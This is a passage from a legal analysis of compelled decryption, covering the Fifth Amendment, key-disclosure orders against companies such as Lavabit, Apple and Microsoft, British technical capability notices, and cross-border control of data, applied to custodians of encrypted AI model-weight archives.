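Critics object that the rule is too easy to satisfy. Most people know the passcodes to their own phones, so an exception that began with tax papers would cover nearly everyone. Kerr accepts that the government would often win and thinks it should. Before encryption was common, police with a warrant could break down a door. He also argues that if courts leave investigators with no way into devices, legislators may adopt harsher measures, such as requiring companies to build in a means of decryption.

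The ACLU of Utah (2022), in a brief supporting Valdez, argued that the exception covers only specified business records that already exist. NACDL similarly notes that the Supreme Court has never applied the exception to anything but business papers. It adds that the Court has twice refused to extend older search rules to phone data, because phones reveal so much about their owners. Those rulings concerned searches, and Kerr replies that the remedy for an intrusive search is a stricter warrant. Still, the history gives a judge a respectable reason to confine the exception to paper, as the Indiana court was inclined to do.

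A more direct reply is that people assert more than Kerr allows when they unlock a device. The D.C. Circuit held that Schwartz had also disclosed the existence, authenticity and ownership of the documents on his phone. Kerr would call those inferences. A witness who admits being at the scene of a crime may help to prove guilt but has not testified to committing the crime. Kerr's argument is stronger, at least for a device that several people might be able to unlock. A custodian may be able to open an archive without knowing which models are in it.

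NACDL also argues that decryption is communicative because it is a kind of translation. But unlike a translator, who must know both languages, a person who types a password need not understand how the encryption works.

### A definition borrowed from cryptography

Kerr pays less attention to how the government can tell whether a suspect has obeyed. Some encryption programs accept a second, "duress" password that opens a harmless set of files instead of the real ones. The Massachusetts court ordered Gelfgatt not to enter a fake password, although it had no way to check. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia argue in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) that the court was relying on Gelfgatt's honesty, which *Fisher* does not allow.

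They propose a definition built around checking. It works as follows:

1. The government presents its evidence, *E*. Many possible states of the world may be consistent with *E*, including different states of the suspect's mind.
2. It specifies a verifier, *V*, which is a procedure for inspecting the result of what the suspect does and either accepting or rejecting it.
3. It describes an example action, *A*, that would satisfy the verifier. The same *A* must work in every state of the world consistent with *E*, and the suspect must be able to perform it in all of them. If such an action exists, *V* is "demonstrable".
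4. The court may then order the suspect to satisfy *V*. The suspect may do so with *A* or by any other means.

This guarantees that the government doesn't depend on the suspect's word, but not that it will get anything useful. For example, a verifier that checks whether someone has said "heads" or "tails" after flipping a coin is demonstrable but gives the government nothing useful. The definition therefore also requires the verifier *V* to "entail" *T*, the action the government wants, such as decrypting a drive and reading out the files. *V* entails *T* if, after any action that *V* accepts, the government can efficiently recover exactly what *T* would have produced.

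If a laptop has ordinary encryption that only one password can open, and the government has proved that the suspect knows the password, compelled decryption passes both parts of the test. The government's verifier checks that the laptop is unlocked and displays its files, and its example action is typing the password. The verifier is demonstrable because, in every state of the world consistent with the evidence, the suspect can type the password and the laptop will open. The laptop can show only one set of files, so any action that opens it gives the government what it wanted.

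Without proof that the suspect knows the password, the evidence is consistent with the suspect knowing nothing about the laptop. An example action must work in that case too, so the government can demand only something that a person with no such knowledge could do. No such demand can guarantee that the government gets the files, so decryption fails the test, and Kerr's three residents win for the same reason.

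If a device has a duress password, Cohen and colleagues would let the government compel the suspect to open the device but let the suspect choose which password to use. To exclude the duress password, the government would need something to check for, such as the file names that officers had seen on Boucher's laptop. This would give suspects a freedom that the Massachusetts court denied Gelfgatt. Cohen and colleagues agree with Kerr, however, that the government need not always know what is on a device.

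Model weights could be unusually easy to check. If a laboratory had published a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file has, an investigator could compare it with the hash of whatever the suspect produced. A single key share is harder to check. In the scheme for dividing a key among five custodians, any number in the permitted range could be a genuine share. Unless the system includes a way to check shares, an investigator would need to combine a share with two others to tell whether it was real.

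Cohen and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the correct reading of the law, and no court appears to have adopted it. The definition also assumes that the government's evidence is true, so a judge can't use it to decide how sure to be that a suspect knows a password, which is the point on which *Fricosu*, *Spencer* and *Jones* differ.

### Four years in jail for contempt

A court that rejects a claim of privilege still can't extract a password from someone who refuses to give it. It can jail that person for civil contempt. The confinement is meant to make the person comply and ends when they do.

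Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent longer in jail for failing to decrypt devices than anyone else in these cases. In 2015 investigators who suspected him of possessing child pornography seized a computer, two external hard drives and his phones. A judge ordered him to produce the devices in unencrypted form. He said he could not remember the passwords for the hard drives. The judge did not believe him, and Rawls went to jail on 30 September 2015, to be held until he complied. Prosecutors had not charged him with any child pornography offence.

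In 2017 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the contempt finding. Rawls had not properly raised his Fifth Amendment argument earlier, so the judges looked only for an obvious error. They found none because a relative had described seeing the illegal images on his equipment, and that evidence satisfied even the Eleventh Circuit's test. In a footnote they suggested that the better question might be whether the government knew he had the password.

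Rawls then relied on a federal statute that bars courts from confining a witness for more than 18 months for refusing to testify or provide information. The government replied that he was a suspect resisting a search, not a witness in a proceeding. In February 2020 the Third Circuit held that the limit applied to him and ordered his release, after he had served more than four years.

The ruling binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit, though the statute applies nationwide. Custodians could serve more than 18 months, because prosecutors can separately charge them with criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience. State courts also have their own rules, and Pennsylvania's courts jailed a lawyer, Beatty Chadwick, for 14 years because he would not hand over money in a divorce. The British offence has a fixed maximum sentence, but a defendant who gives in after conviction still has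 a criminal record. Rawls, by contrast, could have ended his confinement on any day by unlocking the drives, if he was able to.

### Custodians with nothing to hide

All these suspects had reason to fear that decryption would incriminate them. A typical custodian of archived weights would not, and a person without a reasonable fear of incrimination cannot claim the Fifth Amendment privilege. A court can then order the custodian to decrypt the weights, or even to state a PIN aloud, without asking whether the government already knows the password or the files.

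However, the Supreme Court held in *Ohio v. Reiner* (2001) that a witness who denies any guilt can still claim the Fifth Amendment privilege if they have reason to fear that a truthful answer will help build a case against them. Under *Hoffman v. United States* (1951), a judge should accept the claim unless it is perfectly clear that the answer could not incriminate the witness. If someone had stolen a model from the archive, every custodian able to open the archive might reasonably worry about admitting that they could.

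A custodian who is not a suspect is left with more ordinary objections. They can ask a judge to quash a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive. If the order supports a search warrant, it probably rests on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. NACDL argues that an order to decrypt is neither if investigators can open the device themselves. That argument may help the owner of a phone, but not the custodian of a well-encrypted archive. NACDL also notes that state judges may have no equivalent power. A custodian who can't comply, because the card is lost or the laboratory has revoked it, has a defence to civil contempt but will have to persuade the judge that compliance is impossible.

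None of these objections depends on who the custodian is, and a judge could quickly reject them all. The laboratory will usually have stronger grounds for resisting, such as the harm a leak would cause, so the custodian's most useful step may be to tell the laboratory about the order promptly, if the order permits.

### How immunity removes the privilege

If a custodian has a valid claim of privilege, federal prosecutors can overcome it with an immunity order. They need approval from senior Justice Department officials, and a judge must grant the order if the request meets the statutory requirements. The custodian must then comply, but the government may not use the compelled testimony, or anything derived from it, in a criminal case against the custodian, except a prosecution for lying or disobeying the order. It can still prosecute with evidence from independent sources. In *Kastigar v.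 United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this protection is as broad as the privilege and can therefore replace it.

Immunity that covers only the act of decryption is not enough to compel a suspect to decrypt. In the Eleventh Circuit case, prosecutors offered not to use Doe's act of decrypting the drives against him but kept the right to use whatever they found there. A trial judge thought this sufficient and jailed Doe for refusing. The appeals court reversed because the files would have come from his compelled testimony. Prosecutors could hardly give a suspect like Doe full immunity, because they would lose the evidence they wanted.

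Prosecutors who wanted only the weights would have no such difficulty with a custodian. But a grant of immunity could not protect the custodian from being prosecuted abroad for opening the archive. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment doesn't protect people from having to incriminate themselves under foreign law, so a custodian who expected a foreign prosecution could not rely on it in an American court.

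## Orders to companies that hold keys or design the encryption, 2013 to 2026

Investigators who can't make a suspect decrypt data may have more success with the company that runs the service or made the device. In the United States, companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and few would pay daily fines to protect one customer. Since 2013, governments have moved from demanding keys that companies already have to telling them what kinds of encryption they may offer. Both kinds of demand matter to an AI laboratory that encrypts its own archive, because it owns the data and designs the encryption.

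### Lavabit's five keys

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a small American email service with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to attach a device to Lavabit's system to record whom one customer wrote to and when, but not what the messages said. The court sealed the customer's name, though documents released in 2016 pointed to Edward Snowden, who had leaked files about American surveillance shortly before the order.

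The appeal ruling, *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), explains why the FBI's device was useless by itself. Lavabit encrypted paying customers' stored emails so that, in theory, only the customer could read them. A separate layer of encryption protected all traffic between customers and Lavabit's servers, including passwords, and Lavabit held the private keys for that layer. It had only five key pairs, one for each email protocol it supported, and all its customers shared them. Anyone who obtained a private key could read the traffic it protected and impersonate Lavabit's server. The FBI therefore couldn't read one customer's data without a key that also exposed every other customer's.

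Levison told agents that he did not intend to comply and ignored their later requests to talk. On 13 July he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or whenever his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time and could not check his work. Three days later they obtained a warrant for the keys. Levison let the FBI install its device but kept the keys, so most of what the device recorded was unreadable.

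On 1 August the trial judge ordered Lavabit to hand over the keys by the following afternoon. He thought it reasonable to expect the government not to collect other customers' data, though the keys would let it do so. Levison delivered the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until the government had the keys in a usable form. Levison supplied them two days later and closed the service. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data.

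Lavabit appealed, arguing that the "technical assistance" companies must give under the statute on recording devices did not include encryption keys. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the penalties in April 2014 without deciding that question, Just Security notes. Levison hadn't raised it before the trial judge. His only objection to the original order had been one sentence about compromising the rest of his network, and Lavabit had conceded at the August hearing that the government was entitled to the information. Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* calls the ruling "less than it seems" for this reason.

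A laboratory with a separate data key for each model would not have to expose everything at once, as Levison had to. It could also answer the two objections that got his proposal rejected, because archived weights don't change and investigators could check them against a published hash. But it would have to make its legal arguments at the first hearing, unlike Lavabit, which lost what may have been its best argument by waiting until the appeal to raise it.

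### The telephone company and the All Writs Act

Congress wrote the statutes in Lavabit's case for surveillance. When no statute covers the help investigators want, they may turn to the general power in the All Writs Act. *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977) set the test for using that power against an outside company.

FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The company told them which wires to use but wouldn't lease them the spare lines they needed to install the equipment inconspicuously. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge could order the company to help. The majority gave several reasons:

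- The company was not too "far removed" from the matter, since there was reason to believe that criminals were using its lines.
- The help was easy to give. The company used similar devices to check bills and detect fraud, and the order provided for payment.
- The FBI had searched the neighbourhood for somewhere to run its own wires and found nowhere suitable, so it needed the company.
- Congress had shown that it approved of this kind of surveillance.

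The majority also said that courts could not use the Act to impose unreasonable burdens, but it did not say how much work would be unreasonable. Telephone companies rarely had to invent anything to comply.

### Two orders about iPhones

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C owned by the husband's employer, San Bernardino County, which agreed to a search. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would disable both protections and let the FBI submit guesses electronically. Only Apple could do this, because iPhones run only operating systems that carry Apple's digital signature.

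Prosecutors argued that the order concerned a single phone, that Apple could keep the software on its own premises, and that the company's design choices should not defeat a valid warrant. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks. It said its main concern was that other prosecutors would later ask for the same software and thieves would try to steal it. It also argued that Congress had declined to give the government this power and that judges should not grant it.

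On 29 February, in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused a less demanding request. Prosecutors in a drug case wanted data from an older iPhone, which Apple could extract without the passcode, as it had done many times with similar phones. The All Writs Act permits only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", which in Orenstein's view excluded powers that Congress had considered and not granted. A 1994 statute, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, required telephone carriers to make their networks suitable for wiretaps but exempted information services, and Congress had since debated wider duties without adopting them. He added that Apple had no real connection with the suspect's crime, and that the government hadn't shown it needed Apple's help.

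Pym ordered Apple to create a tool, while Orenstein refused to order it to use one it already had. The rulings may have differed partly because Pym issued her order before hearing from Apple. Neither dispute reached an appeal court. On 28 March the government announced that an outside party had helped it open the San Bernardino phone, and asked Pym to withdraw the order. In April somebody gave investigators the passcode to the Brooklyn phone, and the government dropped its challenge to Orenstein's ruling. Magistrate judges' rulings don't bind other judges, so the law stayed roughly where it was in 1977.

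An order to decrypt an archive in the ordinary way would be easier to justify than Pym's order in the San Bernardino case, because the laboratory owns the data, its systems already perform decryption, and no outside expert could open a well-encrypted archive instead. An order to redesign a key service that needs outside approval would be closer to Pym's, and its outcome would be much harder to predict.

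### The keys that Microsoft kept

Investigators don't need new software if a company has kept a copy of the key. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a search warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops in Guam, where investigators suspected a plot to steal money from a Covid unemployment programme. QOSHE's *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data, Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026) carries the Forbes report that revealed the warrant on 23 January 2026. Microsoft confirmed that it had supplied the keys, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*.

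The laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption that Windows turns on automatically on many computers. Owners who are locked out can get back in with a recovery key. CyberInsider's *Microsoft quietly gave FBI access to BitLocker encryption keys* explains that Microsoft encourages owners to store this key in their online account, which is convenient but also gives Microsoft access to it. CyberInsider describes the Guam case as the first publicly known example of Microsoft giving such keys to the police.

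Microsoft says it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year and complies when it has the key and the order is valid. Often it can't help because the owner never uploaded the key. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement said it had no tools to break into devices encrypted with BitLocker. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that storing keys remotely is dangerous because governments with poor human rights records may ask for them too.

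The owners of the laptops were not involved in this exchange. A laboratory that left a usable copy of its archive key with a cloud company would face the same risk.

### Notices to keep or build a capability

The British government can also act against a company that has no key, which it can't do with a disclosure notice. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a Secretary of State, usually the Home Secretary, give an operator a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice obliges the operator to develop and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. That ability can include removing encryption that the operator has applied.

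The minister must consult the operator first and consider the number of users affected, the cost and whether the change is technically feasible. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. An operator that objects can ask the minister to review the notice, which the minister does with advice from a Judicial Commissioner and a Technical Advisory Board. After that, the operator can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

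Under the Act, "operator" includes anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom, or who controls a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the country or controlled from it. Such a service can consist of helping people to create, manage or store communications, so the term covers cloud storage and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. Whether an AI laboratory would count depends on which of its activities are at issue.

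Section 255(8) forbids an operator and its staff from revealing the existence or contents of a notice without the minister's permission. Customers may therefore see a security feature disappear without learning why, and a laboratory under a notice could not tell an outside custodian why it wanted to change their arrangement.

In December 2018, Australia adopted a similar law, usually called the Assistance and Access Act, which created three instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a provider to give help it can already give. A technical capability notice can require the provider to build a new ability to help, and needs the agreement of both the Attorney-General and the minister for communications.

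The Australian law applies to "designated communications providers", a longer and in some ways broader list than the British one. The list includes anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, develops software for such a service, or makes components for devices. Anyone who discloses a notice without authority faces up to five years in prison, though providers may publish the total number of notices they receive over a period of at least six months.

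Australian authorities may not require a provider to build a "systemic weakness" into a form of encryption, a term that under the Act includes a new decryption capability. They may still demand a weakness aimed at a particular person's device. Critics doubted from the start that such a weakness can be confined to one device, since software that opens one phone will usually open others of the same model. Even so, the limit would make it hard for an Australian minister to ban a service only because its provider holds no keys. The British Act has no equivalent limit.

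### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

A public dispute over the British power arose from Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of what customers back up and can decrypt it in response to a warrant. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that when the setting is on, customers' own devices generate and store the keys. Apple never has them, so a warrant served on the company yields no readable data.

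On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice the month before. The Post said the notice required a general ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of customers in other countries. Later that month Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new users in Britain. According to The Record, the law would have prevented Apple from naming the notice as the reason. Apple said only that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. The Post had predicted the withdrawal but said it would not satisfy the demand for access abroad.

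Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about Americans' data, and President Trump compared the demand to the kind of thing one hears about China. Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

The Home Secretary wanted the claim to stay entirely secret and asked the Tribunal not to list the hearing. The judges refused because holding a hearing without telling the public would have been "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). They heard arguments in private on 14 March 2025. On 7 April they ruled that publishing the parties' names and the general subject of the case would not damage national security. They did not say whether the newspaper reports were accurate.

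Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had brought their own claim with two individuals. That July, the Tribunal planned to hear much of both cases in public on the basis of "assumed facts". Lawyers would argue whether a notice of the reported kind would be lawful, without anyone admitting that one existed. In *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*, Privacy International accepted that this would allow an open hearing but complained that it forced everyone to keep up a fiction. The Tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp join the case.

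On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. Other reports said it covered only British users. Five days later the Tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Keenan and Basri infer that the government either substantially modified the first notice or withdrew it and issued another.

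Advanced Data Protection remained unavailable to new British users. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Apple filed a second claim in July 2026, this time against the notice for British users. Liberty (2026) said the case would have far-reaching implications for privacy.

### Confirming what everyone knew

At a hearing on 17 September 2026 the Home Secretary still would not say publicly whether Apple had received a notice. British governments have long refused to confirm or deny particular surveillance operations. They argue that they must refuse every time, because if they denied only the false reports, their silence about the others would confirm them. In February the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, had ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)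 that the Home Office need not tell a member of the public whether it had any information about the reported notice.

On 19 November the Tribunal rejected the Home Secretary's argument and confirmed that Apple had received a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri believe this was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed any specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

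Judges usually accept a minister's assessment of risks to national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed. But they expect to be able to trust how officials prepared it, and here the evidence was weak. The Times had cited Home Office sources confirming the order, and the Financial Times had cited senior British officials. The Home Office's witness said that leak inquiries had found no government source. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Office gave no details of these inquiries and no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

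The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The government had also let Apple discuss the matter with the American Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, as two members of Congress described in a letter quoted in the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges also noted that Google's chatbot would disclose the secret to anyone who asked.

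The ruling gives other companies limited help. The government lost because it had undermined its own secrecy, and the judges left the general policy in place. Section 255(8) still applies, so a company whose notice has never leaked must keep it secret. The judges also accepted that publishing all the material about Apple's notice would damage national security, and they postponed deciding how much of the notice the public may see.

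### The arguments for the notice and against it

The government argues that a company shouldn't be able to put criminals' data beyond the reach of a lawful warrant. On the evening of the ruling, a spokesperson told The Record that judges can authorise searches of a criminal's home, parcels and car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson said that officials never get direct access to a company's systems. Apple had helped British investigators for years, the spokesperson said, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Earlier that day, the government had still officially refused to confirm that the notice existed.

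A minister could fairly describe the notice as "maintaining" an arrangement that had existed for years, because Apple could decrypt most iCloud backups until it introduced Advanced Data Protection, and it can still decrypt those of customers who never turned the setting on. The comparison with a house is weaker. Police who break down a door affect one household, and they do it after a judge has approved the search. A company that keeps keys for all its customers puts all of them at risk, including people whom no warrant will ever name, because a thief or a hostile government may get the keys.

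Apple bases its public case on that risk. It told Computer Weekly that end-to-end encryption, in which only the user holds the key, is more urgent than ever because data breaches keep increasing. It said it was "gravely disappointed" that British customers could not have it. The government would reply that the warrant system already limits what officials can see, but that system doesn't restrict hackers.

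Apple's challenge has five legal grounds, and Stanciuc describes two that the Tribunal can decide entirely in public. The first is whether the power can extend to interception outside the United Kingdom. The second is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second ground, the government could perhaps still require help with data that a company can read, but it could not use a notice to stop the company from offering a service whose data the company cannot read.

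As of December 2026, the Tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, whether it is necessary and proportionate, or whether the secrecy around such notices is justified, which the campaign groups also dispute. The notice's reported limit to British users is still known only from the press. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, but it may not settle these questions because, as Martin notes, the government can withdraw the notice or settle the case to avoid revealing more. The government has already replaced or changed the notice once, and Apple's first claim ended without a ruling on the law.

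### A key that exists and a design without one

Levison and Microsoft each had a key when the order arrived. In such cases the argument is about scope, such as how much the key would decrypt and whether providing plaintext would be enough. A company without a key can fully answer an order by truthfully saying so, as Microsoft does whenever a customer hasn't uploaded one. Apple was in a harder position in San Bernardino because, although it didn't know the passcode, it could use its signing key to weaken the phone's defences, and prosecutors wanted it to do so.

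The notice reported in 2025 would prevent a company from answering that there is no key. It limits which systems the company may build, even though investigators have not yet identified any particular data or suspect. Customers also lose the stronger encryption immediately, even if no warrant ever follows.

American law treats holding keys differently from designing the encryption, at least for telephone carriers. Under the 1994 statute that Orenstein relied on, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier may therefore offer encryption that it can't undo. The Lavabit ruling doesn't change this, because Lavabit's keys already existed.

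A laboratory could put its archive in a similar position by giving independent custodians enough key shares that it could no longer decrypt the weights alone. American prosecutors seeking the key would then have to approach the custodians, unless the laboratory had kept a right to recall the shares. In Britain, a minister might instead try to require the laboratory to keep a means of decryption, if it counted as an operator and the notice power covered the archive. Apple's second ground would be the obvious objection.

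A company that wants to give up its keys would be in a much stronger position if it did so before the minister first wrote to it. In 2024 Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act so that ministers can require certain operators to tell them in advance about changes that would make the operators less able to assist. An operator that asks for a review of a technical capability notice must also preserve its existing abilities while the review continues.

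## Orders that reach keys and data held abroad

A laboratory that no longer holds enough key shares to open its own archive might also send the shares to custodians in other countries. Distance alone gives little protection, because a court can order people and companies within its power to retrieve something from abroad. Protection usually depends on whether the recipient of the order can get the key back.

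### What counts as control

American federal rules require the parties to a lawsuit, and outsiders who receive a civil subpoena, to produce documents and data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever these are. The rules extend to data that a party must first translate into usable form, which would naturally include decrypting it. But they don't define control. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2024) finds three standards in the case law:

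- Legal right: a party controls whatever it is legally entitled to obtain.
- Legal right plus notification: the party must also tell its opponent about relevant material that it knows a third party has.
- Practical ability: a party controls whatever it could obtain in practice, even if it has no right to it.

The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, wants courts to abandon the practical ability standard because some courts have used it to hold parties responsible for documents they could not get.

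The choice of standard matters to California's laboratories because the Ninth Circuit requires a legal right to obtain the material, whereas federal courts in New York often ask about the practical ability to obtain it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the Swiss firm could lawfully have refused to provide them. An independent custodian in Zurich with a contractual right to refuse the laboratory would be in a similar position, unlike a contractor there who had to return a key share on request.

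Moving a key share to a wholly owned foreign subsidiary does little to shield it from a court order, because a parent company can usually direct its subsidiary. Reaching a foreign parent through its American subsidiary is harder. In *Smart RF Inc. v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, Smart RF wanted source code for equipment that Samsung's American subsidiary had supplied to Verizon. The Korean parent had the code. Smart RF pointed to a contract requiring the subsidiary to place source code in escrow with a neutral third party in the United States, but the subsidiary's lawyer declared that it had never deposited the relevant code. The judge refused the order on the ground that a subsidiary does not control its parent.

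A foreign laboratory's American subsidiary could rely on that ruling only if its own staff could not access the archive. The law firm Curtis (2024) warns that courts usually consider digital information to be in a subsidiary's possession if the subsidiary can access it, even if it is stored on a server in Japan.

English courts recognise both legal and practical control, but they look for evidence of an actual arrangement. In *IPJSC United Company Rusal v Whiteleave Holdings Limited & Ors* (2026), the High Court of England and Wales considered documents held by the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel and its subsidiaries. The company's chief executive, Vladimir Potanin, said he kept no files, used no computer or email and had only a Nokia phone for personal calls, so Rusal, another shareholder, wanted him to search the company's documents. The judge found that Potanin had a legal right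 to them under Russian law. He also found that Potanin had practical control of the subsidiaries' documents, partly because a former financial controller knew of no occasion when a subsidiary had refused him.

In England, there must be an existing understanding that a third party will hand documents over. It isn't enough that the third party would probably cooperate or that the two companies are closely related. Goodwin (2021) reports the first English ruling that a subsidiary controlled documents held by its parent, and HSF Kramer lists a 2024 ruling that a party controlled the documents of a sub-contractor and of that firm's own sub-contractor. Both rulings were based on such an understanding.

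A right limited to particular purposes may not amount to control. In *Unilever v Gillette* (1988), a licence entitled Gillette's British company to an American company's documents, but only for developing, making and selling certain products. The court refused to order their disclosure for a lawsuit. A laboratory that could recall a key share only to replace a custodian who had died could likewise argue that it did not control the share.

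### When a foreign law forbids compliance

A laboratory that controls a key share abroad may still face prosecution there for handing it over. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss holding company had sued in 1948 to recover assets that the United States had seized during the Second World War. The U.S. government suspected the company was a front for the German firm I.G. Farben and obtained an order for the records of the company's Swiss bank. Swiss law made disclosure a crime, and the Swiss authorities formally confiscated the records but left them at the bank.

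The company obtained waivers from bank customers and permission from the Swiss government, and eventually produced more than 190,000 documents. Because it couldn't produce the rest, the trial judge dismissed its claim. The Supreme Court held that the company controlled the records despite Swiss law, since otherwise owners could use any country's secrecy laws to hide assets. But it reversed the dismissal because the company had acted in good faith and fear of prosecution was a weighty excuse. At trial, the judge could still draw inferences against the company from the missing records.

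The government had argued that the company deliberately chose Switzerland for its secrecy laws. The Supreme Court said this would have had a "vital bearing" on the penalty if the lower courts had found it true. A laboratory that sent its key shares to a country because that country's law forbade disclosure could therefore undermine its excuse, especially if it had advertised the reason.

The Eleventh Circuit's *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984) involved a company that made less effort to comply. In March 1983 a grand jury investigating drug and tax offences served a subpoena on the Canadian bank's Miami office for records in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank said that secrecy laws in both places prevented it from complying. It spent much of its time asking prosecutors to go through the foreign courts instead, and a Cayman court ordered it not to produce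 the records. The American judge fined the bank $25,000 a day, for a total of $1,825,000.

The appeal court upheld the fine after weighing the two countries' interests, the hardship to the bank, where the bank would have to act, its nationality, and the likelihood that enforcement would work. The judges reasoned that a bank that chose to do business in several countries had accepted the risk of conflicting orders. The U.S. Department of Justice now calls such demands "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas" in its manual for prosecutors.

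However, the amount of the fine is a poor measure of the penalty for obeying a foreign prohibition. Only $100,000 of it related to the days before the Cayman governor permitted disclosure. The rest was for Bahamian records, which the bank was free to produce by the time the fine started but had not searched for properly.

In civil cases, U.S. courts deciding whether to order disclosure of material held abroad usually weigh the factors from the Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale et al. v. United States District Court* (1987). Two people injured in the 1980 crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa sought documents from two manufacturers owned by the French state. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, under which courts in different countries request evidence from one another. They also cited a French "blocking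 statute" that makes it a crime to supply commercial or technical information for foreign proceedings except through a treaty.

All nine justices agreed that the Convention did not displace American procedure, but four would have generally required litigants to try it first. The majority left this to the trial judge, who should consider:

1. how important the material is to the case;
2. how specific the request is;
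3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether there is another way to get it;
5. which country's important interests would suffer more, from refusal or from compliance.

The blocking statute mattered only to the extent that its terms and enforcement showed a real national interest in withholding particular material. France did little to enforce it. The best-known conviction under the statute came twenty years later, when a lawyer was fined €10,000.

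Most of these factors would weigh against an American laboratory. A request for the weights of a named model is specific, the model probably originated in the United States, and there may be no other source. If a country's only connection with the model were a safe containing one key share, it would also struggle to show an important interest in keeping the share there. The laboratory would have a stronger case if the foreign government had its own reason for restricting access, such as export controls on dangerous models.

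English judges can also order disclosure that foreign law prohibits. The party resisting disclosure must show a real risk of punishment in practice, and the judge weighs that risk against the importance of the documents. Potanin's experts identified possible offences under Russian law but no specific risk of prosecution.

### Emails in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a New York magistrate judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft supplied some account information from the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were stored in Dublin, even though its staff could have done so without leaving the country.

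The trial court ruled for the government. In July 2016 the Second Circuit reversed, holding that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute the government had used to get the warrant, did not reach data kept abroad. The court distinguished *Bank of Nova Scotia* because the bank had been asked for its own records, while Microsoft held a customer's. The ruling would therefore have done little to protect a laboratory that stored its own weights in Dublin.

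The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month, and the justices dismissed the case as moot. The Act requires providers to disclose data in their possession, custody or control, whether it is inside or outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this restored the law as it stood before 2016 and gave investigators no new authority. The Act covers companies that offer communication services, or computer storage and processing, to the public. According to Inside Privacy, these companies must also already be subject to American jurisdiction, though they need not be American.

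A cloud company that stores a laboratory's archive is the obvious example. The laboratory holds its weights as its own data, not a customer's, so investigators seeking them from the laboratory would use an ordinary subpoena or warrant. Since 2017, the department has advised prosecutors to approach a business before its cloud provider, as a normal practice, unless this would compromise the investigation.

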